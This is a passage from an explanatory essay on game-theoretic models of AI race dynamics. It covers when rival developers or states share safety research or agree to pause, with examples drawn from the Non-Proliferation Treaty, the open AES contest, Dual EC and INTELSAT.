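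Birch has so much to gain that it can do more to keep Alder sharing. Suppose Birch puts more work into its reports, which raises its cost to 2 and makes them worth 5 to Alder. Alder's threshold falls to 0.6, so it keeps sharing until $q$ exceeds 33 per cent. Birch's threshold rises to only 0.33.

But sharing won't last, however patient the leader is, if the leader loses more by sharing than it gains from the laggard's disclosures, because $c/v$ is then greater than 1. American officials thought this had become true of sharing with Britain in 1942, when they decided they could build the atomic bomb without British help.

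The formula also assumes that nobody fails to share by accident. But Alder's lawyers might hold up a report for a month, and Birch might mistake the delay for cheating. If Birch then stopped sharing forever, one mistake would end a useful exchange. A milder rule is tit-for-tat, in which each side starts by sharing and then copies whatever its rival did last. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but one accidental lapse can set off a long series of retaliations.

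Birch can avoid this by sometimes overlooking a lapse. In a long exchange where the next round counts almost as much as the present one, Alder gains 3 by withholding and loses 4 if Birch retaliates once. Birch can therefore overlook at most one lapse in four, because if it overlooked more, Alder would do better by withholding.

### A joint pause has the opposite problem

When rivals agree to stop developing something, the laggard may be the first to leave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that consider a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If its rival is pausing, a country prefers to pause as well when:

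$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P_{\text{lose}} - 1$$

$C$ is the harm from a disaster, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, and $W$ is how much worse it is to lose than to win. A country that wins by racing has a $1-s$ chance of causing a disaster. $P_{\text{lose}}$ is the country's chance of losing if both countries behave alike, and $B$ measures the advantage of racing while the other country pauses.

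Suppose $W$ is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and $1-e^{-B}$ is 0.5. A leader with a 30 per cent chance of losing would pause however mild the disaster, but a laggard with a 70 per cent chance would pause only if $C$ were at least 0.75. The laggard has more to gain from cheating, which would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 46 per cent, compared with 70 to 82 per cent for the leader.

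A leader may lose interest in sharing knowledge because it learns too little in return, while a laggard may reject a pause in development because it would stay behind. An agreement that combines sharing with restraint might satisfy both.

### How *The IAEA Solution* works

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing one powerful technology. The deal can work even if the laggard has nothing to teach the leader, because the laggard offers restraint in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons.

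The powerful technology is "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Two states compete for it in a series of rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. Each discovery may turn out to be transformative AI. The winner then benefits in every later round, and the loser pays a cost in every later round.
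4. If the race isn't over, the state with more knowledge can share some of it.

Ordinary discoveries are useful too. Suppose a discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that has it alone, but 0.45 to each state if both have it. Under the pact, the leader passes on an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The leader's income then rises by 0.45 a round instead of 0.9, and the laggard's also rises by 0.45, so the gap between them stays the same.

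In return, the laggard does no research. If it breaks this promise, or if the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both states go back to racing and never cooperate again.

The leader gives up half the value of its discoveries, but it is certain to reach transformative AI first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard saves the cost of research. It also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because it receives only technology the leader has already tested.

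### Why the size of the gap matters

Stafford and Trager give an example in which research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time and one discovery in ten is transformative AI. The winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. Each state's research causes an expected 0.25 of damage a round to both states.

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers the pact | Prefers to race | Race |
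| 2 | Prefers the pact | Prefers the pact | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race | Prefers the pact | Race |

If the laggard is very close, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is far behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to offer it something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In the example, the pact lasts for 25 rounds on average, until the leader reaches transformative AI.

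Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never does, because it no longer fears a race. This result depends on ordinary discoveries being fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race because the laggard gives up anyway. If they are worth too much compared with the expected damage from failures, no pact is possible at any gap.

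Today's AI may be closer to this last case, since AI models already earn large revenues and are useful to armies. A laggard that stopped its research would have to give up much of this income, or trust the leader to keep supplying equally good technology. The prospects are better if the laggard gives up only the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could allow related work, just as countries without nuclear weapons can study nuclear energy.

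### Why not simply pay the laggard?

If the leader pays its rival instead of sharing technology, the deal can remove the leader's reason to keep paying. Suppose the United States pays a rival every year to stay out of a race. The American lead grows each year until the rival is so far behind that it would not race even without the money. The United States can then stop paying. The rival foresees this and resumes racing shortly before the payments would end. The United States foresees that too and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin.

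When the leader shares technology, its lead does not grow, so the laggard can still return to the race. *The IAEA Solution* identifies this threat as the reason the leader keeps its side of the agreement. Sharing technology has the greatest advantage over payments when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away, though in some other cases only payments work.

A leader may get no agreement if its rival is too weak to punish a broken promise, because the rival then cannot trust the leader to keep its promise. This is an exception to the usual advice about bargaining power, which is to keep a rival weak.

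### Can the pact survive secrecy?

Either side might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager first let the laggard do research that the leader can't see. The laggard can't openly use what it finds without revealing that it cheated, and an accident would also expose it. In some versions of the model, the laggard still gains from secret research, so the leader refuses to share from the start. In others, the laggard is better off being honest, for example because accidents are very damaging or transformative AI is a long way off.

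In the version of the model where the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't tell when a new discovery has obliged the leader to share, so the two agree on a timetable, such as one transfer every five rounds. This can work, but bad luck can end it. A leader that has found nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

Sharing on a timetable would suit safety research fairly well. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might release everything it had learned up to a certain date. If Alder promised Birch all its safety findings more than a year old, Birch would not need to know what Alder found last week.

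The model leaves out several things that could matter, including more than two players, sabotage, and a way to measure a "unit" of research. It also covers knowledge about AI in general, including how to operate it safely, rather than safety research alone. A leader would give up less by sharing only safety research, because much of it does little to improve a rival's models. For the same reason, safety research is probably worth less in a bargain, and it may be too little to offer a rival in exchange for giving up a powerful technology.

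### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager test their idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although a 2004 United Nations report estimated that at least 40 countries could build them at fairly short notice.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that let five states keep their weapons and offered everyone else nothing. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years.

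The United States and the Soviet Union began revising their draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, which must not hamper those countries' economic development.

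Nuclear inspections can deter a country from diverting material to weapons, and they let other countries supply technology with more confidence that it will stay in peaceful use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*.

Parts of this history fit the model well. The nuclear states made concessions because several other countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry them. Most of the rest were far enough from building one that they found help with nuclear energy more attractive. Sharing also made nuclear energy safer, since the IAEA now advises countries on preventing reactor accidents and protecting fuel from theft.

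The historian Dane Swango disputes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an exchange. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of help was still essential to persuading the countries that renounced the bomb to join. Swango himself records that these countries said they could not join unless they received something in exchange.

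Even if the reply is right, shared technology was only part of what persuaded countries to forgo the bomb. Many also had American or Soviet protection, which made a bomb of their own less necessary. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that shared technology alone can persuade a state to give up a powerful weapon.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an even weaker precedent for a deal between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union, the rivals that wrote its first draft, kept their own bombs and restrained weaker states. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that small countries under a great power's protection will take risks that a great power would not. The closest equivalent in AI would be a joint offer from the United States and China to share safety methods with other countries that agreed to stay out of some dangerous kind of research.

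### Did nuclear aid help countries to build bombs?

Help with one technology can make a related one easier to build. Stafford and Trager cite three statistical studies as evidence that countries that received technical help with peaceful nuclear activities were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. In one of these studies, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined technical aid from the IAEA itself. If the aid caused the weapons programmes, the bargain contributed to the proliferation it was meant to prevent.

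But a country that already wants a bomb has a special reason to ask for help with reactors. To see how misleading this can be, suppose 20 out of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. A quarter of those 20 start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid, and none of the other 80 ever starts one.

| | Countries | Want a bomb | Start a programme | Share that start one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
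| Receive aid | 40 | 16 | 4 | 10% |
| Receive no aid | 60 | 4 | 1 | 1.7% |

Countries with aid are six times as likely to start a programme, although the aid has no effect. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing countries with similar enemies, incomes and industries, but they cannot directly observe a government's secret intentions.

The studies' main finding also leaves out an important benefit. Matthew Fuhrmann, who wrote one of them, also found that countries which joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of aid had persuaded some countries to join, because most suppliers required membership after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

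Aid can make treaty members more likely to start a weapons programme, but it can also reduce that risk by persuading countries to join. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of starting a programme if it stays outside the treaty, 5 per cent if it joins without aid, and 8 per cent if it joins and receives aid. Aid looks harmful when members are compared only with each other, but if the country would join only in return for aid, offering it lowers the risk from 20 to 8 per cent.

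*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate, even among people who want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, about whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. For AI, the evidence is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of help. Sharing a way to protect models from theft is more like providing a lock for a nuclear fuel store, while sharing a method that improves a model's performance is more like teaching someone to make the fuel.

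### Matching remedies to failures

Exchanges between rivals break down for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

| What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| One side collects a large benefit and then leaves | Small reciprocal steps |
| Nobody notices cheating until it is too late | Verification |
| The recipient suspects a hidden flaw, or the rivals cannot agree on a fair exchange | Open publication |
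| Neither side wants to disclose first, or to the other directly | A neutral clearing house |
| The recipient breaks its promises once it has what it wanted | Access that the giver can withdraw |

### Small reciprocal steps

If Alder gives its rival Birch all its safety findings at once, Birch has no more findings to gain by sending something back. If Alder releases them over eight quarters, and Birch sends something back each time, either can stop as soon as the other fails to deliver, so neither risks more than one quarter's findings.

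However, if the number of steps is fixed, the companies never start sharing. Birch knows that nothing will follow the eighth release, so it has no reason to send anything in return for it. Alder foresees this and withholds the eighth release. The seventh release then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier one.

The rivals can avoid this by exchanging something that never runs out, such as warnings about jailbreaks and accidents. New models bring new jailbreaks and accidents, so a company that stops sending warnings always risks losing future ones from its rivals. This may be one reason the members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings more readily than methods.

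Limited cooperation can also lead to broader cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together to measure nuclear tests. The experiment helped arms control talks progress and created relationships that some of the scientists' successors could build on in the 1990s.

But a long series of small transfers can add up to a large one. Bucknall and colleagues describe how American companies' joint ventures in China significantly boosted Chinese industry. In AI, Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory also produced work that benefited other countries. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly improved AI worldwide. Rivals that share in small steps should add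 up the total from time to time, because no single step will look dangerous.

### Verification

The condition for repeated exchange assumes that a company discovers cheating after one round. If discovery takes $k$ rounds, a cheat enjoys its rival's disclosures for longer, and the condition becomes:

$$[d(1-q)]^k \geq \frac{c}{v}$$

With the same figures as before, a short delay makes a great difference to the leader.

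| Rounds before Birch notices that Alder is withholding | Alder keeps sharing if $q$ is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | Alder does not share even if $q$ is 0 |

Faster detection also makes breaking a joint pause less attractive. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, keeping an agreement is worth 1 and losing a race is worth 0. Cheating is worth the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster and by the first cheater's chance of winning, and the agreement is stable if the result is less than 1. Suppose winning is worth 2 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the first cheater has a 70 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.12 and the agreement fails. If devices on the chips expose the cheating sooner and this chance falls to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.96 and the agreement is stable.

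Even good verification does not guarantee cooperation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, verification can make a joint slowdown stable, but a race is also stable, so firms that expect each other to race will do so. Punishment also cannot take back the lead a firm has already gained by cheating.

Many governments would object, more practically, that inspectors learn secrets. American and Russian scientists found a partial answer for nuclear warheads, which they demonstrated at Los Alamos in 2000. Their sealed device, called an information barrier, measured the radiation from a container but displayed only "yes" or "no" to a question agreed in advance, such as whether the plutonium inside was weapons-grade. Nobody saw the exact measurements, which would have revealed secrets about the warhead. A similar device for AI might show whether a training run had used more computing power than an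 agreed limit, without revealing what the developer was training.

The governments never used the information barrier to check a treaty, because relations between them got worse. An inspector can check whether a known warhead exists, but even a better device would not make it easy to prove that an AI company has no undisclosed safety findings. Verification therefore suits promises about computing power and tests better than promises to share everything useful. A timetable like Stafford and Trager's is more practical for sharing, because a missed delivery is obvious.

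### Open publication

A company that publishes a safety method does not need its rival to keep a promise. The rival also has less reason to fear a hidden flaw, because independent experts can examine the method.

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, shows how well this can work. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited anyone to propose a replacement for an ageing American cipher. It received 15 proposals from 12 countries and asked the public to attack them. Researchers found successful attacks on five. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and let everyone use it for free. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects bank payments and much other traffic around the world.

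NIST needed this openness because it couldn't force companies to adopt its choice, and many cryptographers suspected it of being too close to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. Letting its critics test the candidates gave them a reason to trust the winner.

Sharing AI safety research is harder than sharing ciphers for two reasons. Some safety methods improve a rival's models, whereas a better cipher does not make a rival's computers more powerful. Experts also know much less about how to test an AI model than how to test a cipher. Publication is therefore most promising for work that has little effect on capability and that outsiders can check, such as software for running safety tests.

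Free publication also weakens the incentive to pay for research, as Arrow warned. Governments can reduce this problem by paying for safety research and requiring the results to be public. But if a method would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, rivals still have to share it privately or not at all.

### A neutral clearing house

Alder and Birch may each have a useful report but refuse to send it first. A clearing house can solve this by collecting both reports, checking that they describe real faults, and releasing them at the same time. It can also remove the companies' names, so that a report does less damage to the company that wrote it.

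A clearing house with many members can report how each one behaves, so a company that withholds findings risks losing help from every other member instead of just one. In a simple model of cooperation through reputation, members keep helping only if the chance that others know how a member has behaved is greater than $c/v$. With the earlier figures, the clearing house would have to detect and report at least three-quarters of the times Alder withholds findings to keep it sharing, but only about a sixth for Birch.

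Stafford and Trager propose a similar arrangement for states, in which an organisation like the IAEA would share knowledge with countries that promised to avoid certain research, and could help organise sanctions against any that broke the promise. They think it could also make agreements easier to negotiate, since each country would deal with one body instead of every other country.

The danger is that a powerful member will control an organisation that the others believe is neutral. This happened in encryption a few years after the open contest. The NSA promoted a method of generating random numbers called Dual EC, which had a flaw that the agency wanted for its own use. The method contained two fixed values, and anyone who knew how they had been chosen could predict the supposedly random numbers and read messages that relied on them. Some experts objected that the method was slow and odd,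 but an international standards body adopted it in 2005 and NIST followed in 2006. Leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the problem in 2013. Two years later Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, said that an attacker had altered one of the values in its products and decrypted some customers' traffic.

Members can protect themselves by insisting that the clearing house explain its technical choices and by testing whatever they receive. They could also have it share only descriptions of faults and methods, from which each member would write its own software. Chinese companies would probably still distrust a clearing house based in Washington, and American companies one based in Beijing. Hiring staff from several countries would reduce that distrust, but it would also give spies more opportunities to get at members' reports, which are all held in one place.

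### Access that the giver can withdraw

Alder can switch off a monitoring tool that runs on its own computers, so if Birch has promised to admit inspectors in return for the tool, Birch has a reason to keep the promise for as long as it needs the tool. This addresses the commitment problem more directly than the other remedies do.

The United States led the creation of INTELSAT, an international organisation for satellite communications, in 1964, when American companies were well ahead in the technology. Members shared the satellites and learned in detail how to build and run ground stations. By 1979 even the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had stations that used the system. But the United States did not share its launch technology, which was similar to that of long-range missiles, and for almost two decades all of INTELSAT's satellites were launched from Florida. Because access to the satellites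 was cheap, most countries had little reason to pay for their own rockets.

France paid for them anyway because it disliked depending on American launches, and it developed its own launch site in French Guiana. Any country that fears losing access to a tool has the same incentive to build its own, so threatening to withdraw the tool can gradually destroy the threat's value. If Birch expects Alder to cut it off one day, it will start building a replacement now.

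The model in *The IAEA Solution* suggests a second problem. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use a technology over the internet without explaining how it works. Like a payment, this access would not help the laggard build the technology itself. The leader's advantage would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race. The leader would then have less reason to keep providing access.

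INTELSAT reduced its members' fear of dependence by giving them more control. The American company Comsat began with about 60 per cent of the votes and managed the whole system. After long negotiations, the members cut its share to 40 per cent in the 1970s and agreed to phase out its role as manager. Alder could make a similar concession by letting an independent board decide when it may switch off Birch's monitor, or by leaving a copy of the monitor's code with a third party that would release it if Alder broke the agreement. Alder would lose some leverage, but Birch would have less reason to spend money replacing the monitor.
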